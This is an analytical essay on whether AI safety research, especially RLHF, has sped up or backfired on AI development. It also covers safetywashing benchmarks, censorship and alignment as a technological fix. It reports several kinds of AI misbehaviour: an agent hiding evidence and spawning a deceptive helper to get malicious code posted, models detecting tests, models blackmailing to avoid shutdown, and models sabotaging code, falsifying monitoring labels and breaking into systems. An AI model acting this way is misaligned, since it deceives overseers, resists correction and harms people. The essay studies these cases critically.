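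Another reply, mitigation, challenges the second premise, because a later failure need not do more damage if people can contain it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation also depends on fallible people, and that undoing damage takes more precision than causing it, just as flattening a ripple in a pond is much harder than making one. They also worry that mitigation may delay some failures until AI is much stronger.

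But they concede that fixing handles to the cliff might still be a great idea, even though the climber would get higher. The handles would make her less likely to fall, and she could also grab one on the way down. A reliable way to shut down a model is like one of these handles. The argument therefore applies to measures that prolong the climb without softening the fall, but many AI safety measures do both to some degree.

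Holists object that the argument looks only at the first failure. Some hope that a more serious failure would teach people more, and others hope that AI's benefits would outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is bad on every climb, and that a bet on AI's overall benefits is too speculative.

Cappelen and colleagues give the strongest holist example themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. You should obviously still save it. They accept this, but reply that an AI apocalypse isn't certain in the way the attacks on the town and the city are. An attack on the village might also lead the town to protect itself. And if AI looks safe, it may attract more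 money and bring about the apocalypse sooner. Their conclusion depends heavily on what people do after a first failure, which isn't covered by the four premises.

### Ten stages with and without safety

Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose AI develops in ten stages. A failure in the first stage kills 10,000 people, and the toll doubles with each stage, reaching about five million in the tenth. The table gives the expected deaths for different levels of safety.

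| Chance of failure in each stage | Chance of no failure in ten stages | Expected deaths if the first failure ends AI development | Expected deaths if development always continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.1% | 50,000 | 5.1 million |
| **10%** | 35% | 445,000 | 1.0 million |
| **1%** | 90% | 94,000 | 102,000 |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the first failure ends AI development, Cappelen and colleagues are right that moderately good safety measures can raise the total harm. Cutting the chance of failure from 50% to 10% per stage makes expected deaths almost nine times as high, because AI usually gets much further before it fails. Expected deaths don't drop back below 50,000 until the chance falls to about 0.5%, so a developer who can make a system only fairly safe is in the worst position.

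If development continues after every failure, each safety improvement saves lives in proportion to its size. Withholding safety improvements in the hope that a small, early failure will stop development would then only cause avoidable harm.

The result also depends on when development stops. Suppose developers agree in advance to stop after five stages, or at the first failure if that comes sooner. Cutting the chance of failure at each stage from 50% to 10% then reduces expected deaths slightly, from 25,000 to about 22,000, whereas over ten stages the same cut increased them. If development never stops, failure is certain unless the risk per stage shrinks towards zero fast enough.

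Real accidents don't always end a technology. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people in 1937 and ended the use of passenger airships. The sinking of the *Titanic* killed about 1,500, but shipping lines added lifeboats and kept building liners. AI companies have so far acted more like the shipping lines. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that after a wave of incidents with misaligned models, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, though neither stopped.

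A safety measure that prevents a small accident also removes the warning that the accident would have given, so it can raise the total harm. Suppose a small accident would kill 10,000 people and a later, large one would kill a million. Without the measure, the small accident is certain, but there is a 20% chance that it would shock governments into preventing the large one. Expected deaths are then 10,000 plus 80% of a million, or 810,000. With the measure, the small accident doesn't happen, and the large one follows unless the measure prevents it too. The measure therefore lowers expected deaths only if it has more than a 19% chance of preventing the large accident.

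Warnings can also come without accidents. Cotra wants independent investigators to publish as much of their evidence about AI companies' systems as possible, so that outside scientists can judge it. A published test in which a model tries to escape its monitoring might alarm governments without killing anyone, though probably less than a disaster would.

The two cases also differ morally. The climber chose to climb, and she is the one who gets hurt. The 10,000 people who died in the small accident would not have agreed to die as a warning to others. It seems quite reasonable to reject the premise of common decency when the plan is to leave strangers unprotected so that others can learn from the accident, though Cappelen and colleagues think that rejecting it to escape the argument is a bit desperate.

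### When the models are safe because they are weak

Until recently, Anthropic's models have had limited capacity for harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR, the evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but Anthropic could have vetoed it and did not.

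METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already rested partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that a later model, Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and was persuaded largely by other signs that the model couldn't do the work.

Reassurance that depends on models being weak becomes less reliable as they improve, even if nobody weakens the safeguards. Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.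 Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. A company that relies on its models being weak could therefore find out late that they no longer are.

None of this shows that safety work has made the models dangerous. That would be true only if safety work led developers to build stronger models, and a company in a race may build them whether its models are safe or not. Withholding safety work from one company also does little good if a dozen others are in the same race. The climber argument is strongest for a measure that reduces failures only moderately but leads managers, customers or regulators to accept a much stronger model. It is weakest for a measure that would still limit the damage if the model turned out to be misaligned.

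A developer can test for this before it starts training a new model by asking whether its safeguards would be enough if the model were capable of serious harm. If not, the developer should stop at that level of capability until they are. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research serves a similar purpose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

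## Has alignment research sped up the AI it was meant to make safe?

Safety work can backfire if it leads developers to build stronger models, or customers to use them more. RLHF is the best case for checking whether this has happened. Alignment researchers developed it to make AI safer, OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and its main inventor and his critics have both estimated how much it sped up AI development.

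### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily define. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train the robot, which could do a backflip after about 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work for one person. The team also saw the method's weakness straight away. A simulated hand that they were training to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

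Christiano meant this as a first step. He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble once people could no longer judge an AI's work, and he wanted to study how to solve that problem. But most researchers he talked to thought learning from human judgements would cost too much to be practical at all.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 showed that an alignment method could do more to please customers than making a model a hundred times larger. About 40 contractors wrote and compared answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, and OpenAI used the results to retrain GPT-3, its large language model from 2020. The retraining took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Raters preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred those of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks that called for sticking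 to a supplied text, the new model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but more when they asked for toxic text.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By January about 100 million people a month were using it, according to the bank UBS. Microsoft was reportedly investing another $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google was hurrying to release a rival.

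### Christiano's defence

That same month, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He granted that RLHF made AI more useful. But he thought a company could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good conversations, and that somebody would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. His "wild" guess was that his work between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful systems forward by a few days.

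He thought the benefits were larger. Researchers who have built a basic solution can see how it fails instead of speculating. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques. In his view, withholding RLHF would also have delayed progress only a little, because people would have underestimated the models for longer and then invested faster when they found out. Keeping AI unhelpful to slow it down, he argued, is like opposing a better tax code so that the public will go on hating taxes.

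Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. By that measure, $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at the most powerful systems.

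Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano couldn't claim credit for its benefits, and if they wouldn't have, he was to blame for the speed-up. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters. That is a good answer as long as he counts the benefits and the harm over the same period. If RLHF would have appeared a year later without him, he can claim a year's head start on the problems that come after it, but he also has to count whatever effect a year of earlier sales had on the pace of AI.

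His figure of a few tenths of a percent covers only his own effect, and he placed himself among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI. If a hundred people each speed it up by 0.3%, together they speed it up by about a third. Someone choosing a job can reasonably consider only her own share, but a funder of a whole research field needs to know the total.

### Would chatbots have taken off without RLHF?

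In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney, threatened some users and urged a journalist to leave his wife. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Relying on those guesses, Habryka called the chatbot economically unviable and took it as evidence that RLHF had been essential. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot online, so even an alarming product could stay on the market.

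A study by Meta researchers later that year supports Christiano. They trained a model to imitate just 1,000 carefully chosen answers, with no RLHF. In 65% of comparisons, people found its answers at least as good as those of an RLHF-trained OpenAI model from 2022. But the Meta team already knew what a popular chatbot sounded like, and they admitted that hostile users could get poor answers from their model more easily than from a commercial one.

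Other companies were also close behind OpenAI. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022 and was keeping it for safety research. That September, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. If OpenAI had held back, a rival would probably have released something similar within a year or so. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Sparrow team, had built up OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. So the rival would have relied on the same small group of alignment researchers.

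RLHF may well have brought the chatbot boom forward by several months. Its effect on when dangerous AI arrives was probably smaller, because companies were already training much larger models. OpenAI, for example, had finished training GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT.

Nielsen (2025), a physicist, argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. If so, alignment work can speed up the danger without reducing it, even if RLHF works perfectly. This conclusion is too sweeping, since developers also use RLHF to train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. But anyone who can obtain a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can undo much of this training, and the investment that RLHF attracted has already sped up AI development.

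### Rewarding high scores

By November 2026 Christiano had become much more worried. He told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the chance of an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, a problem the simulated hand had made clear in 2017.

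Christiano's example came from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. A grader who checked only whether the agent had completed the challenge would have given it full marks.

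He also warned that models can detect tests and change their behaviour in response (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is relevant to an old objection that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them. In 2023 Christiano replied that RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of the problems and study them. Researchers now have plenty of examples, but it is harder to know how many they have missed if models can detect tests.

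In an interview with Patel that month (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. That would be true even if alignment research had never sped up AI, so his proposal need not be a confession that it did, though critics might read it as one.

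### Which safety tests measure safety?

People often mistake a more capable model for a safer one, which makes it hard to tell what alignment research has achieved. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much capability and safety overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine each model's scores into the single number that best captured the differences between the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety test, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on the test matched their ranking by capability.

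They used Spearman's correlation for this. It equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 80%. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results, with safety scored so that higher always means safer.

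| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| **GPQA** | Answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising strong AI | 77.7% |
| **CrowS-Pairs** | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
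| **Human-written jailbreaks** | Refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoids harming others in text-based games | −49.9% |
| **Sycophancy** | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| **WMDP (biology)** | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, a test of alignment with human preferences, therefore tracked general ability more closely than many ability tests track each other. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, and they found that about half of the safety benchmarks could be used this way.

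How closely a calibration score tracks accuracy can depend on the formula used. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 80% sure. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It gets 0.10 and the first gets 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

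These findings show that a company can train a bigger model and report better safety scores, but not that safety research makes models more capable. They also don't show that RLHF caused the rise in flattery, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same pattern in base models, which haven't had this training. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but this goes beyond their evidence, since a bad test of alignment may only mean that nobody has devised a good one.

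The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed as models became much stronger. MASK, a 2025 follow-up by Ren and others, had a similar result. It first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

### Judging research by the balance

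The idea behind the safetywashing study goes back to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks, who also worked on that study, and Mantas Mazeika. They warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and propose judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A project that improves both equally does not change the balance.

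One way to apply this is to compare when dangerous AI arrives with when methods good enough to control it arrive. Research helps if it brings the second date forward by more than the first. Suppose RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by eight weeks, half of Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT. Then it did good only if it brought adequate safety methods forward by more than eight weeks, though on Christiano's guess a few days would be enough.

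But Christiano expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they can experiment on models that are close to being dangerous, so losing time before then matters less. If ChatGPT moved the whole timetable forward by a month, researchers lost a month in which they had only weak models to study, and the later, more useful period stayed the same length. A speed-up during that period would shorten it. By this reasoning, research like RLHF was easier to justify in 2017 than it is now.

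The rule favours work that does little to improve the product, such as catching models that lie or protecting models from theft. Companies have less reason to pay for such work, so governments and donors need to. The rule is hard to enforce, however, because researchers usually estimate the side effects of their own projects. It could also become an excuse for neglecting work that greatly helps both safety and AI progress. Learning how a model reaches its answers, for example, might speed up AI and still be the only way to find out whether the model is lying.

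### The same methods in a censor's hands

Alignment research can also do harm without speeding up AI development. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) points out that alignment methods work for whoever chooses the values. A government can stop a model from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre with the same methods a developer can use to stop it from explaining how to make a bomb.

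Their main example is China. Regulators there reportedly require companies to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also shape a model's answers to suit their views. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, apparently by changing the instructions it receives before every conversation. Some of these changes also led it to praise Hitler.

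Removing a subject from a model's training text is expensive, but the model then can't reproduce that material. Retraining with RLHF is cheaper, but users can get round it more easily. Standing instructions and output filters cost very little, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

Censors would have had other tools without alignment research. China can block foreign models, and Western models give somewhat censored answers in Chinese because much of the Chinese text they are trained on has already been censored. But a Chinese company that couldn't control its chatbot's political answers would have had trouble releasing it, so alignment methods probably helped open that market.

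Judging research by the balance between safety and capabilities misses this harm. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, did well in the safetywashing study because general ability doesn't improve it. Yet a censor also wants a model that nobody can trick, and Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for people living under repressive governments. They still don't want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned models have already harmed people and more independent ones could do much more harm. They ask for outside audits, standard tests for censorship and a choice of competing models. Competition would help readers in free countries more than people whose governments decide which models they may use.

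### Laboratories founded for safety

Concern about safety has also led people to found AI companies. OpenAI's founders hoped to develop AI more responsibly than Google, and Anthropic's founders hoped to do better than OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor. In the 2023 discussion, Christiano conceded that the strongest case against people like him was that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place, and that this case had little to do with RLHF.

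Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. It held back its first Claude model in 2022 and said the next year that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Holding Claude back didn't delay the chatbot boom, because OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind the next spring, so a safety-minded competitor may have raised standards, though governments were asking for such policies too. But Anthropic has since become one of the strongest competitors in AI, and it has removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

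On 9 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed the warning, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Two days later, Benton explained his own move to METR (2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

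In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged others to follow. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that staff who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders, and that for years he played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to continue it. Bengio has a stake in this, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has no shareholders, but companies could use its discoveries to make better products, as they did with RLHF.

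Christiano instead joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. This is a reason for worried staff to organise, whether they stay or leave together. If they leave one at a time, the company can replace them with people who worry less. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Each may be right that leaving alone would change little, but the race continues as long as they all reason this way.

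The job matters too. Bengio's advice is much better for someone who makes a chatbot more pleasant, whose resignation may hurt sales a little, than for someone who tests it for dangerous abilities, unless the tester can do the same tests from outside. If the tester resigns, the company may release the chatbot anyway, with less idea of what it can do.

### Evidence about the road not taken

We can't observe how AI would have developed since 2017 without RLHF, but we could get better evidence of its effect. A company could train the same base model with and without a safety method, then ask customers what they would pay for each version and ask its own lawyers whether they would allow its release. This would measure the commercial effect far better than comparing Sydney with ChatGPT, which differed in many ways. Internal documents from Google and Microsoft could show whether ChatGPT caused them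 to spend more in 2023 or only prompted them to announce plans they already had.

Independent discoveries would also help in estimating how much time a publication saved. If three unconnected teams were working on a method when one of them published it, the publication probably saved the others only a few months. The teams working on RLHF were closely connected, so their progress is little evidence of how long unconnected teams would have taken.

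The speed-up shows in sales figures, but the safety benefit is harder to measure because nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. This makes safety work look worse than it is. On the other hand, the people who know a method best have usually spent years on it and would like to think it helped. Christiano and Habryka had to make their estimates after ChatGPT was already famous. Before publishing a method, researchers could write down how much they expect it to increase sales, how soon they think others would find it, and which later safety work should depend on it. An outsider could check those predictions a few years later.

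## Is alignment a technological fix?

Older technologies can help us predict what an AI safety method will do, because engineers have often offered technical answers to social problems. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "technological fix" as praise for such answers. He coined it in 1965, according to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*.

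### Weinberg's case

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argues that social problems are harder to solve than technical ones because more people have to change their minds. Dangerous driving is a social problem because millions of people drive badly, so solving it by persuasion means persuading millions. A technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore wanted government laboratories to look for devices that would get round social problems without anyone having to be persuaded to behave differently. If people insist on driving drunk, engineers can build cars in which they survive the crash. If California is short of water, nuclear plants can desalinate seawater so that residents don't have to use less.

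His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because it frightened governments that preaching had never improved.

Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes are "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example of this was again the peace kept by the bomb. He thought technology would never replace social reform but could allow more time for it.

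Some of his predictions came partly true. Israel now gets most of its drinking water from the sea, though from plants that force water through membranes, not from the giant nuclear complexes he expected within twenty years. He was also enthusiastic about the contraceptive coil, which a woman in India had to accept only once, while she had to remember a pill every day. India's clinics fitted well over a million coils in the next few years. The coil left women with fewer decisions to make, but they still needed nurses. Many had heavy bleeding and couldn't get follow-up care, and demand fell.

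The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess had broader objections, which Johnston describes in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. Naess thought that technological fixes protect current ways of life, because the people who commission them decide what counts as a reasonable solution, and that engineers define problems too narrowly and underestimate side effects. He is often right, but protecting the status quo is sometimes right too. For example, a man who needs a pacemaker shouldn't have to wait for society to become less stressful.

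### Vaccines and reading lessons

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, two scholars of science policy, tried to work out when fixes succeed. They published *Three rules for technological fixes* in *Nature* in 2008. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the rules are:

1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
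2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all of these conditions. A measles vaccine protects a child even if the nurse is bored and the parents are disorganised, because the protection comes almost entirely from the vaccine itself. Doctors can see whether it works by counting cases. Vaccination began with folk wisdom and trial and error, without much theory, and researchers have been improving the same basic device for more than two centuries. Some people have always opposed vaccines, but the technology has kept advancing.

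Teaching children to read meets none of them. The result depends on the teacher, the child and the home as well as the method. Experts disagree about what good teaching looks like, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective in a century.

They were a little too pessimistic about teaching children to read. Mississippi's fourth-graders ranked 49th among American states in reading in 2013 and 9th in 2024, after the state retrained its teachers in phonics, sent coaches to weak schools and held back children who couldn't read. This took thousands of people about ten years. A problem that doesn't meet the rules can still be solved, but slowly, through training and organisation.

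A technology can also fit the rules and still disappoint. Sarewitz and Nelson thought machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were a promising fix for climate change, but these still capture less than a ten-thousandth of annual emissions, largely because they cost too much, which the rules don't cover. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) suggest using the rules to screen technologies as one step in a longer process of choosing between them, which seems about right.

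### Refrigerators and insects

The gases that replaced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a successful technological fix. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, and their chlorine destroyed the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A refrigerator with a gas that doesn't harm ozone protects the ozone layer no matter who owns it, scientists can measure the chlorine in the air, and manufacturers already knew how to make refrigerators. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances covered by the 1987 Montreal Protocol. In 2022 a United Nations panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

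The fix needed a law, however. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. The fix also caused a new problem. Over a century, a common substitute warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced was several times worse, but governments agreed in 2016 to phase down the substitutes as well.

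Insecticides were a less successful fix. The ecologist David Pimentel estimated that American farmers used more than ten times as much insecticide in 1989 as in 1945, yet the share of their crops lost to insects rose from 7% to 13%. They would probably have lost more if they had simply stopped spraying. But insecticides had encouraged many of them to plant maize in the same field every year, which helped the pests, and the pests had also become resistant.

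Resistance can spread fast. Suppose one insect in a million can survive a spray that kills 99% of the others, and its offspring inherit the ability. Each spraying makes resistant insects 100 times as common relative to the rest, so after three sprayings they are half the population.

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules don't distinguish problems that adapt to a fix, such as insects exposed to a spray, from problems that don't, such as chlorine atoms controlled by a treaty. This difference is important for AI because a criminal can look for ways round a safeguard, and a model in training can learn to pass a test without losing the fault the test was meant to detect.

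### Teaching a model to refuse

Much alignment work isn't a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because it repairs technical faults, such as a model deleting a user's files after she told it not to. Alignment becomes one when someone offers it as the answer to a social problem, such as terrorism or reckless competition between companies.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a fairly good fix for misuse. A tester can send a thousand requests for help with nerve gas and count the refusals, though the criteria are less clear when a security engineer and a thief ask the same question. Developers also have a standard technical core to improve, which consists of training the model on examples of refusal and filtering its inputs and outputs.

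The weakness is in cause and effect, because a model that refuses to explain something usually still knows it. Some developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge with further training, called unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to unlearn material about cyberattacks and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A more promising approach, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules that the developer can switch off.

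As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to each new jailbreak with a better filter. This work never ends, so it is more like spraying crops for insects than vaccinating children, but it can still limit the harm.

### Teaching a model to be good

Developers can't list every bad thing an AI agent might do, so they also try to give models a good character that will guide them in new situations. The best evidence on how far this works comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model blackmailed, sabotaged research or framed someone for a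 crime after different kinds of training. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 22% |
| **Examples of resisting similar temptations** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Similar examples that include ethical reasons** | 29 million | about 3% |
| **More examples with reasons** | 85 million | about 1% |
| **Advice to people with ethical dilemmas of their own** | 3 million | about 1% |

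Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the tests made surprisingly little difference until the examples included reasons. Training on examples of advice, in which a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, worked with far less text, even though these examples were quite unlike the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader set of tests.

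Direct training gave a misleading result in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic sold to customers. Anthropic had trained it on temptations like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this sort of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

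In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they are first trained on different descriptions of the values their developer wants. Examples of good behaviour evidently only partly determine what a model learns from them.

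These improvements are real but limited. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods generalize much better than others, not that most generalize well.

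More recent failures support Lindsey. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

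Character training is therefore closer to teaching reading than to vaccination. Its effect depends on everything else in a model's training, people disagree about what good character is, and a standard method is only beginning to emerge. Mississippi's experience suggests that patient work can still achieve a lot, but a developer shouldn't promise results by a particular date.

### Interpretability and the race

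Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. For years the most ambitious of them hoped to explain a model completely, piece by piece. Google DeepMind's team moved away from that aim in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. His team now focuses on catching misbehaviour and finding its causes. This work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human supervisor to read.

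Sarewitz and Nelson's rules favour the narrower aim of detecting faults. Researchers can secretly train a model to misbehave, give it to an auditor and see whether her tools reveal the fault, so the criterion for success is clear. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, could help with such audits. No comparable test exists for understanding a whole model, and the field keeps changing its basic methods. Sarewitz and Nelson would still fund research into whole models, but as basic science with a significant chance of failure. Even a perfect interpretability tool would only diagnose faults, and somebody would still have to repair the model or withdraw it.

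Preventing a race between developers meets none of the rules. Companies race because of what they expect their rivals to do, and making one company's model more honest doesn't change those expectations. Developers also disagree about how much caution is enough. Engineers can build equipment that detects secret training runs, but it will be useful mainly after governments or companies have an agreement to enforce. Naess's complaint is strongest here, because a company that treats better alignment as its answer to the race can go on racing.

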